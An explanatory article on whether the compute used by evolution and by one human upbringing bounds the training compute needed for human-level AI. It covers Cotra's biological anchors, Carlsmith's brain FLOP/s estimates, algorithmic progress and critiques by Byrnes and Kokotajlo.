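# Do evolution and child development set limits on the compute needed for human-level AI?

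## What is being bounded, and the three methods of estimating it

Human intelligence evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each child then spends two or three decades learning what an adult knows. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to estimate how many elementary operations nervous systems carried out in each process. They use these estimates to judge how much computation engineers would need to train an AI system that matches a person. Some treat the total for one upbringing as a lower bound and the total for animal evolution as an upper bound. Others start with a hypothetical artificial network the size of a human brain and extrapolate the computation needed to train it from experience with smaller networks.

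Such estimates are useful for forecasting because the price of computation and the budgets of AI companies both follow trends that a forecaster can extend. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the reasoning behind the best-known report of this kind: if computation is a key bottleneck to progress, a forecaster can use it as a measurable proxy for when advanced AI will arrive.

### Operations, rates and totals

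Compute is measured here in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of numbers with fractional parts. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Each step up in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the amount by ten, which makes 10^27 a thousand times as much as 10^24. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she called optimistic for a training run in 2020. At that price, 10^24 FLOP costs $10 million, 10^27 costs $10 billion and 10^31 costs $100 trillion.

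FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a machine works, while FLOP measures the total work it has done. Training an AI model is measured in FLOP. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) until it performs well enough, and the total number of operations this takes is the training compute. Running the trained model is measured by the FLOP/s it needs to work at a useful speed. Cotra compared the computation needed to run a brain to the energy a manufactured object consumes in use, and the computation of a whole upbringing to the energy spent on making the object.

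A computer fast enough to run a mind is therefore no evidence that anyone can create such a mind. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gave the speed of the Japanese K computer, then the most powerful in the world, as 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain. Nobody could run a human-level mind on the K computer, because nobody had written or trained one. A training run on it would have taken about three years for 10^24 operations and about 300 quadrillion years for 10^41.

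### The three methods

Those last two totals are the main estimates from the methods that count computation in nature. The lifetime method adds up the operations one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, on the assumption that a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about as many. The result is about 10^24 FLOP.

The evolution method adds up the operations of all animal nervous systems, from the earliest creatures with neurons to modern humans. The reasoning is that natural selection, a wasteful search, found human intelligence with this much computation, so engineers who search at least as efficiently should succeed with the same amount. The result is about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the lifetime figure.

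The network method estimates training compute with a scaling law instead of counting past biological computation. A scaling law is a formula fitted to existing models that relates performance to size, training data and compute. The forecaster applies it to a hypothetical artificial neural network that performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain, and gets estimates from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, measured in the learner's own time, it takes to produce one useful training signal. A model that predicts the next word can learn from an error at once, while a model that learns to plan a research project might have to wait months to find out whether a plan was good. In a variant of this method, the forecaster bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in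 the human genome, which is far smaller than the number of connections in a brain.

### Bounds and best guesses

Suppose a driver wants to know how long it will take to reach a town 200 kilometres away. The speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour, so the drive will take at least two hours if the driver obeys it. A neighbour once cycled the same road in fourteen hours, so the drive should take at most fourteen if the car is no slower than the bicycle and the neighbour did not have an unusually strong tailwind. Someone who knows the road expects the drive to take about three hours. Two hours is a lower bound, fourteen is an upper bound and three is a best guess.

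Each bound holds only if its conditions are met. The bounds also give little help in choosing a best guess between them. In the road example, nobody who knew the road would guess eight just because it is the midpoint of two and fourteen.

When forecasters use the biological counts as bounds, these likewise depend on assumptions, which the forum post *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* sets out. Training a human-level model takes at least the resources of one upbringing, assuming that artificial learning algorithms are less efficient than the ones humans are born with. It takes at most the resources of human evolution, assuming that engineers can search at least as well as natural selection did and that evolution was not lucky. The lower bound does not hold without the assumption about learning efficiency, since a better learner than a child could need fewer resources. If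 evolution was lucky, a second search of the same size might fail, so the upper bound would not hold.

Cotra used the same two counts differently. She called them anchors and built a probability distribution for the true requirement around each. She centered the lifetime distribution about a thousand times above the raw count, because human engineers usually do worse than nature. The distribution was wide enough to leave a substantial probability below 10^23 FLOP, but she excluded that range because companies could already afford that much compute and had not produced human-level AI. She also allowed about a 10% chance that the true requirement was higher than the evolution anchor. Treating her lifetime count of 10^24 FLOP as a minimum, or her evolution count of 10^41 FLOP as a maximum, requires premises that she did not rely on.

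The network method gives only a best guess, not an upper or lower limit. A useful model might be much smaller or much larger than a brain, and the formula for its training data comes from models many orders of magnitude smaller.

### Why a requirement needs a date

As training methods improve, it takes less compute to train a model to a fixed level of performance. This decline is called algorithmic progress. In one of the first careful measurements of it, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image-recognition models and stopped each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The best 2019 design needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had used, which means the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months.

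A statement such as "human-level AI needs 10^31 FLOP" is therefore incomplete without a year. Cotra chose 2020. She asked how much compute it would take to train the target system with that year's architectures and algorithms, allowing researchers roughly two to five years to work out the design. She used all the methods to estimate this quantity and accounted for later improvements in a separate step.

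Forecasters usually take that step using effective compute, which is the physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms, and a forecaster can compare it directly with a requirement stated for 2020.

The compute requirement depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra had expected efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, while later data from Epoch AI suggested that it tripled every year. Over six years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by about 5 and the faster one by about 730. A requirement of 10^31 FLOP in 2020 would therefore have fallen by 2026 to about 2 × 10^30 at the slower rate and about 1.4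 × 10^28 at the faster one.

Neither rate is fixed. Astral Codex Ten added that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had worried about the opposite error, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a system that does not exist yet.

The date of an estimate affects the floor and the ceiling differently from the guess. Better software will not change the number of operations in a childhood, but the floor's premise, that artificial learning is less efficient than a child's, could stop being true. Cotra expected estimates for years after 2020 to put some probability on requirements below 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime count. The ceiling's premise, that engineers can search as well as evolution, only becomes easier to satisfy as methods improve.

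### From the child machine to a forecast

Both biological comparisons go back to the beginnings of the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution in a table that matched the machine's structure with hereditary material, changes to the machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection.

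Turing hoped that the process would be "more expeditious than evolution". He wrote that survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and that an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a suitable change instead of relying on random ones. That passage already contains the premise that engineers can search at least as well as evolution. Turing thought that machines were probably fast enough already, and he measured the task by the length of the program rather than the number of operations. He estimated that about sixty people, each producing a thousand digits a day, might finish it in fifty years if they wasted nothing.

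From the 1970s onwards, other writers turned the comparison into an argument that AI was feasible. Shulman and Bostrom traced the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 drew a parallel with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible well before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means; if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long; therefore, they probably will.

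Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, the success of blind evolution shows that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, so clever engineers should manage it by some method. They pointed out that this needs separate evidence that engineers are clever enough, and that with enough confidence in engineers the appeal to evolution is unnecessary. In the second, engineers could rerun an evolutionary search on fast computers, so the argument depends on how much compute the search would need. They roughly estimated that simulating evolution neuron by neuron would remain infeasible even after another century of steady improvement in chips, unless a more efficient search cut the compute by many orders of magnitude. Both versions also infer from the evolution of intelligence on Earth that it is not hard to evolve. An observation selection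 effect may undermine this inference, because every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence in its own past, however rarely that happens.

Ajeya Cotra's report moved the discussion from whether human-level AI was feasible to when it would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation interested in funding AI safety, asked Cotra for this estimate while she was a senior researcher there. The project grew out of conversations with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but she presented the conclusions as her own, not the foundation's. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. When she released the report in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the particular estimates were "very much in flux", since most of her effort had gone into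 the structure.

That structure combines the 2020 training requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, the price of computation and how much companies would be willing to spend, and gives a probability for each future year. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the original output as roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### Human-level and transformative AI

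Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which is not quite the same thing as human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom defined human-level systems as ones that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They added that AI was unlikely to match people evenly in every domain, because software was already far ahead in many. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a Cold Takes summary of Cotra's report for general readers, uses the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra quantified this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. She thought that a single model could have that effect either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering.

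A system might pass Cotra's test for transformative AI without matching people in every area. She considered cases in which people make up for a model's weaknesses and the combination still transforms the economy. Transformative AI might therefore need less compute than human-level AI, so a lower bound for human-level AI is not necessarily a lower bound for transformative AI. An upper bound applies to both more readily, because a company that had trained one human-level system could run many copies of it, provided that each copy was cheap enough to run.

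## Converting nervous systems into computer operations

All three methods calculate a total from a nervous system's estimated rate in FLOP/s, so an error in that rate affects all three totals.

Few scientists have tried to estimate this rate directly, and many of the published figures are informal. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, compared the main approaches in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, and Cotra's forecast drew on it. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

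### Counting spikes at synapses

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. A brief electrical pulse, or spike, then travels along its output fibre to synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The commonest way to express a brain in FLOP/s is to count these arrivals and assign each one a number of operations:

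FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses by most estimates, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Neurons can exceed 100 spikes a second at their peak, and many earlier writers assumed an average of 10 or even 100. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy that spikes consume. He cited a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 using assumptions that all understate the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, which may have inflated the older figures. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second, while Cotra quoted 0.1 to 2.

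The last input is the number of FLOP needed to reproduce each spike's effect. If all that matters is that a spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, a computer can reproduce it with one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure was 100 FLOP. This covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else that a single addition omits.

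Multiplying the low values gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. Middle values, such as 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, give about 10^15. That was also Carlsmith's median for the kind of brain model he took most seriously, and Cotra adopted it as her central estimate. The ends of the range are rough, because Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how much a tenfold or hundredfold margin would cover. He called his choices of "low" and "high" unprincipled.

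Learning adds less compute than one might expect. Simple rules for strengthening and weakening synapses take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the standard training method for artificial networks takes about as much compute again as running the network. Carlsmith thought 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning too. He added nothing for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as neurons but by one estimate use only 3 per cent as much energy each.

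Earlier estimates that used the same multiplication ranged from 10^12 to 10^17. Their agreement is weak support, because they shared a method and differed mostly over synapse counts and firing rates. The weakest part of that method is counting operations only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regarded the updates without spikes as an engineering problem and doubted that the brain's tasks require them.

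### What it costs to simulate a neuron

The spike count leaves out what happens inside the receiving neuron, which combines its inputs and then fires or stays silent. Simulating this can take about as much compute as processing the spikes. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, but the average synapse receives less than one spike a second, while a simulation may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more.

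The compute needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much of its physics the programmer includes. Shulman and Bostrom gave figures for four levels of detail. Carlsmith gave a figure for a fifth, the Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns with two equations.

| Model | What it represents | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Groups of neurons, averaged | 1 to 10 | 10^11 to 10^12 |
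| Simple neuron | Inputs summed until they reach a threshold | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | A wider range of firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Ions crossing the membrane of a single compartment | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Multicompartment | Separate voltages along the cell's branches | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^20 to 10^21 |

Carlsmith's best guess was that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require, and he used the compute it would need as his upper figure for firing. Simpler models had predicted real spikes fairly well. In one review, they accounted for 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a major type of cortical cell. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, bypassing the dendrites, the branches that receive most synaptic input.

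The main evidence for a higher figure concerns dendrites. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed NMDA receptor currents from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those currents. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for every neuron would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the central estimate.

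Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence. The work was then new and unpublished, and Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough. They had also aimed to match the exact voltage and timing of every spike, and it is unclear how much of that precision the brain uses. In addition, the amount of compute needed to predict a system does not show how much the system can compute. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody can use a hurricane to run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure.

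Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, offered an argument for a low estimate of the compute that dendrites add. Dendrites branch like a tree, so the number of places where they can combine signals nonlinearly cannot exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear step takes 10. Without dendrites, the total is 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each process 100 inputs, it is 1,120, and even one branch per input would multiply the total only about elevenfold. The argument works best if the estimate already counts compute for every input at every time step. If it counts compute only for spikes, updating a few hundred branches every millisecond could still raise the total a hundredfold or more.

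### Reproducing a function without the tissue

Simulating a computer chip can take far more computation than doing the chip's job. Carlsmith considered the V100, a processor used for AI, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14, or 200,000 times fewer. When programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor, it ran at a thousandth of its original speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. Someone who knows what the transistors compute can write a program that computes the same thing without simulating their physics.

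Parts of nervous systems may allow the same shortcut. In a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, researchers think the electrical dynamics of the dendrites and cell body amount to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, all of which a program can do directly. Other researchers have found that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If the brain uses many unreliable cells to hold one value, a computer might store the value once. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further work, because it could make the compute required much smaller than his range of estimates.

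His second method, the functional method, tries to use the shortcut. It estimates the computation needed to do the job of a part of the brain that engineers can already replicate, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec had applied it to the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of a million output fibres needs ten edge or motion detections a second, at 100 calculations each, for a total of 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

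More recent networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20 for a brain. These figures differ from Moravec's largely because of the choice of task. Moravec counted the detection of edges and motion and left out other retinal functions, such as anticipating movement. The newer networks are built to predict the full pattern of spikes, some of which may not matter to vision. The rest of the brain also differs from the retina, with more feedback between cells and probably more capacity to change with experience. Carlsmith gave the retina-based estimates less weight than the spike count for reasons like these.

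The shortcut also requires knowing what task each circuit performs, and nobody knows that for most circuits outside the senses and the control of movement. A simplified model might leave out something essential, so Carlsmith's range could be too low, not only too high.

His range also estimates how much compute would be enough. He compared it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, from which a builder could learn that 100,000 bricks are enough but not how few would do. Paul Christiano, another adviser, expected that for some tasks the brain is already close to the most efficient possible design. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and without it 10^15 FLOP/s cannot be treated as a minimum. Anyone who derives a lower bound on training compute from this figure needs a separate reason to think machines cannot do the same work with less.

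### Limits from energy and communication

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (about 310 kelvin). A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith reported a published figure from Sandberg of about 2 × 10^22 bits a second. Sandberg divided the same 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the energy per bit used here.

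This is an upper bound because nothing suggests that the brain is close to the minimum possible energy use. Carlsmith cited an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second.

Converting the limit on erased bits into a limit on FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer can match the brain with no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Simulations of brain tissue easily exceed that ratio. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, tens of millions of times the limit. Landauer's principle also places no limit on operations that erase nothing. Carlsmith did not think the method airtight, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit.

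His fourth method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many signals pass between the brain's neurons each second, then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a few existing computers. This gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked the inputs, and the brain's ratio may be quite different.

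### A nematode

The evolution method also requires compute rates for much smaller animals. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses. The central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s across 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. At the same rate, the worm would need 7,500 to 75,000 FLOP/s. The usual round figure for the worm, 10,000 FLOP/s, is a little over one operation per synapse per second.

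Other assumptions give very different estimates. A simple neuron model at 1,000 FLOP/s per cell gives about 300,000 FLOP/s for the worm, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model gives about 360 million. Counting spikes may also be a poor method for this animal. Carlsmith noted that some invertebrate neurons release chemical signals continuously, in amounts that vary with voltage, without needing to spike. Updating each of the worm's synapses every millisecond would take at least 7.5 million FLOP/s.

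A working simulation of the worm would help settle how much computation it takes to match the worm's nervous system. Biologists have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. He did not think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle.

### Whether FLOP is the right unit

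A brain does no floating-point arithmetic. It has no standard clock, uses noisy and partly analog signals, and stores long-term memories in the same tissue that does the computing. Some operations that need many transistors on a digital chip need almost no hardware in an analog system. For example, two electric currents add when their wires meet. A critic can fairly object that a brain has no true FLOP/s rating.

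Carlsmith agreed that the brain's "FLOP/s equivalent" is not well defined, so he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to turn the brain's inputs into equally good outputs. That question makes sense even if nothing in the brain resembles a FLOP, just as a builder can ask how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. If the task depends on an analog process that takes many FLOP/s to imitate, the answer is higher.

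The reply covers only arithmetic, not other computing resources such as memory. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the synaptic strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, and he cautioned against using his figures to judge whether a particular computer could match a person. A machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s may spend much of its time waiting for data.

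## Counting the computation in one human upbringing

The lifetime method multiplies the brain's estimated rate by the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an intelligent person to get from infancy to peak productivity. At her central rate for the brain, the sum is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

She noted that the count should perhaps start at conception, when genes begin to direct the building of a brain, but an extra nine months barely changes the total. The total is small even by 2019 standards. That year, DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

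The age of maturity has little effect on the result. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning methods, thought 30 years was far too long. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he pointed out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and even they did not spend every minute learning efficiently. Using 15 years instead of 30 halves the total, while going from the low end to the high end of Carlsmith's range for the brain's rate multiplies it by 10,000.

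| Brain rate | 15 years | 18 years | 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

### An earlier count, and 300 years of Go

Carey (2018) made a similar calculation in a guest post for AI Impacts, two years before Cotra. He imagined an AI system with a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and data, and enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years. He argued that such a system should learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an 18-year-old can. This argument is about how much compute would be enough and sets no minimum, because a system with a better algorithm might need less.

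Carey took his brain rates from a collection of published estimates with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's figure. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The lowest estimate gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the highest, for a simulation of the brain's chemistry, about 6 × 10^33. Carey matched the median to a simulation of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, but such a simulation needs about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of the median.

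He also considered the objection that machines learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, or nearly 300 years of continuous play at an hour a game. Simulating a brain for 300 years instead of 18 takes about 16 times as much compute, or 9 × 10^27 FLOP at Carey's median rate and 9 × 10^24 at Cotra's.

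Carey could not tell whether this second milestone was too high or too low. General intelligence should take more examples than one board game does. But AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games, needed about a tenth as many examples. Simulating a brain may also take more computation than the brain uses for thinking.

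When he wrote, the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every three and a half months. He calculated that at this pace it would pass the median childhood milestone within three and a half years. Epoch AI later found evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it.

### Why Cotra moved the estimate up to 10^27

Cotra centred her estimate a thousand times above the raw count partly because existing models needed far more experience than a human lifetime provides. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading at normal speed would take about 100 billion seconds to read that much text, or 100 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar had 10,000. These systems were far from transformative,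 and Cotra saw no reason why a more capable one would need much less data.

However, these figures measure data, while the lifetime method counts operations. Astral Codex Ten put GPT-3's training compute at about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of one upbringing. OpenAI could train it on a hundred lifetimes of text with that little compute because the network was much smaller than a brain. Needing a lot of data therefore implies needing a lot of compute only if the eventual model also has to be close to the size of a brain.

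Cotra thought a human-level model would have to be larger than the brain, and in her network method she assumed one that uses ten times as many FLOP/s. In that method, a tenfold increase in size raises training compute about a hundredfold, because a bigger model needs more operations for each second of experience and also more seconds of experience. She concluded that the lifetime estimate needed a larger correction than the tenfold one she had applied to the brain's rate.

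Cotra also relied on Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought training a model was more like manufacturing, so she applied a penalty of 1,000, where the two ranges meet. The analogy is loose and gives little reason to prefer 1,000 to 100 or 10,000.

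Her last reason was that babies may be born with useful biases, such as a rough idea of what faces look like or an expectation that objects have edges. Even if engineers can easily give a model the same biases, they may need some trial and error to find out how, or the model may need extra training to catch up.

Cotra called her correction of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary and gave it a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. If the lifetime method was the right one, she thought a thousand upbringings' worth of compute had about an even chance of being enough.

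### The efficient-markets update

The distribution was so wide that it included amounts of compute AI companies could already afford, which Cotra considered a major point against the method. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. If a training run at that price, or even one costing between $30 million and $1 billion, could produce a transformative model, she would have expected some well-funded company to have done it already, or at least to have trained models with a massive economic impact. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the hypothesis in economics that market prices already reflect the information available to investors.

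To apply it, Cotra set the probability of every total below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left totals above 10^27 alone. Between those points she applied a discount that shrank steadily with each power of ten. She then rescaled the remaining probability to add up to one. The update removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime method's probability, compared with about 10 per cent for the short-horizon version of the network method and less than 5 per cent for each of the others. According to Epoch AI's summary, the update moved the lifetime median from about 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP. Cotra also counted the lost probability as evidence against the lifetime method, which ended up with a weight of 5 per cent in her forecast.

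Cotra also had a related objection, that the change would be too sudden. If transformative AI were that cheap, the value AI models add to the economy each year could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate growth. Most technologies do not develop that way. She accepted that markets are sometimes wrong and that progress is sometimes abrupt, but she would still have expected investors to value AI more highly if the lifetime figure were right.

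The argument depends on the assumption that companies knew how to use the compute. Cotra's estimate allowed researchers two to five years to design the model, so the absence of a transformative model in 2020 may only mean that nobody had done that work yet. Her cutoff at 10^23 is also separate from the floor that others derive from the lifetime count. She based it on what companies had failed to build by 2020, so it would be the same whether a childhood took 10^20 operations or 10^30.

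### The lifetime count as a best guess

Cotra saw two ways the lifetime estimate could be right. The model might be much smaller than a brain, running on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, and learn from signals that arrive every 1 to 10 seconds. She doubted this because it would mean engineers had found far more efficient architectures than natural selection, and because feedback on the most valuable skills probably takes longer to arrive. Or a model the size of a brain might learn from vastly less data than existing trends implied, but Cotra knew of no plausible way to achieve that within a few years.

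Byrnes accepted that neither was likely for the kind of neural network that companies were training, but he was considering a different kind of system. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's networks. He also assumed that nobody understands this algorithm yet but that researchers eventually will. Cotra had explicitly set this possibility aside, and Byrnes said he did not exactly believe all of it himself.

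On those assumptions, most of Cotra's objections no longer apply. We couldn't use the scaling laws of current networks to predict how a different algorithm would scale. An algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does. The efficient-markets argument would also fail, since no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also thought that Cotra's thousandfold correction counted the same inefficiency twice. He argued that Carlsmith had already allowed for the inefficiency of computers when he converted synapses into FLOP/s. Byrnes compared this to estimating electricity use. If a chip performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another thousand because human technology is generally less efficient than nature would be a mistake, since the 200 kilowatts already includes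 that difference.

This is a good objection to the manufacturing analogy, but it does not address Cotra's evidence about data, because converting a brain's activity into FLOP gives the compute needed to run the brain's own algorithm. If engineers have to use a worse algorithm, they will need extra compute that the conversion does not include.

Byrnes's best guess was that a mature system would need much less than 10^24 FLOP. His example was a central pattern generator, a circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating the neurons and their connections takes many operations, but a programmer who knows what the circuit does can replace it with a single line of code for a sine wave. Chips also work about ten million times faster than neurons, so they can run step-by-step calculations that would take a brain too long.

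Byrnes considered it plausible (a probability of more than about 25 per cent) that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery. He guessed that building the software and hardware would take three to six years. Training might take only months. AlphaStar's run lasted 14 days, so ten times as much compute on the same machines would take 140 days, provided that engineers could divide the new algorithm among chips as easily as AlphaStar's. Training would take much longer if the system had to learn by handling real objects and talking to people in real time, but Byrnes expected videos, books and virtual environments to supply most of the experience.

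Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, reached a similar position without assuming a secret algorithm. He compared AI with powered flight. People built a working aeroplane at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, although in 1900 engineers did not understand many things that birds did, including how they soared and kept their balance. Kokotajlo argued that the size of a network and the length of its training might play the same part in AI as engine power did in flight. He did not think it mattered much that the brain is intricate and efficient, because evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where a crude one would work.

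He says the comparison is weak evidence because it is a single case and someone could have picked another. Stars are proof that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, for example, but engineers have spent decades trying to build a fusion power station. The more useful part of his argument is a test for sceptics. To show that the lifetime figure is too low, they need to identify something the brain has that AI also needs, and explain why researchers will not find it soon after they have enough compute. Learning from little data is a reasonable candidate, and the one Cotra emphasised.

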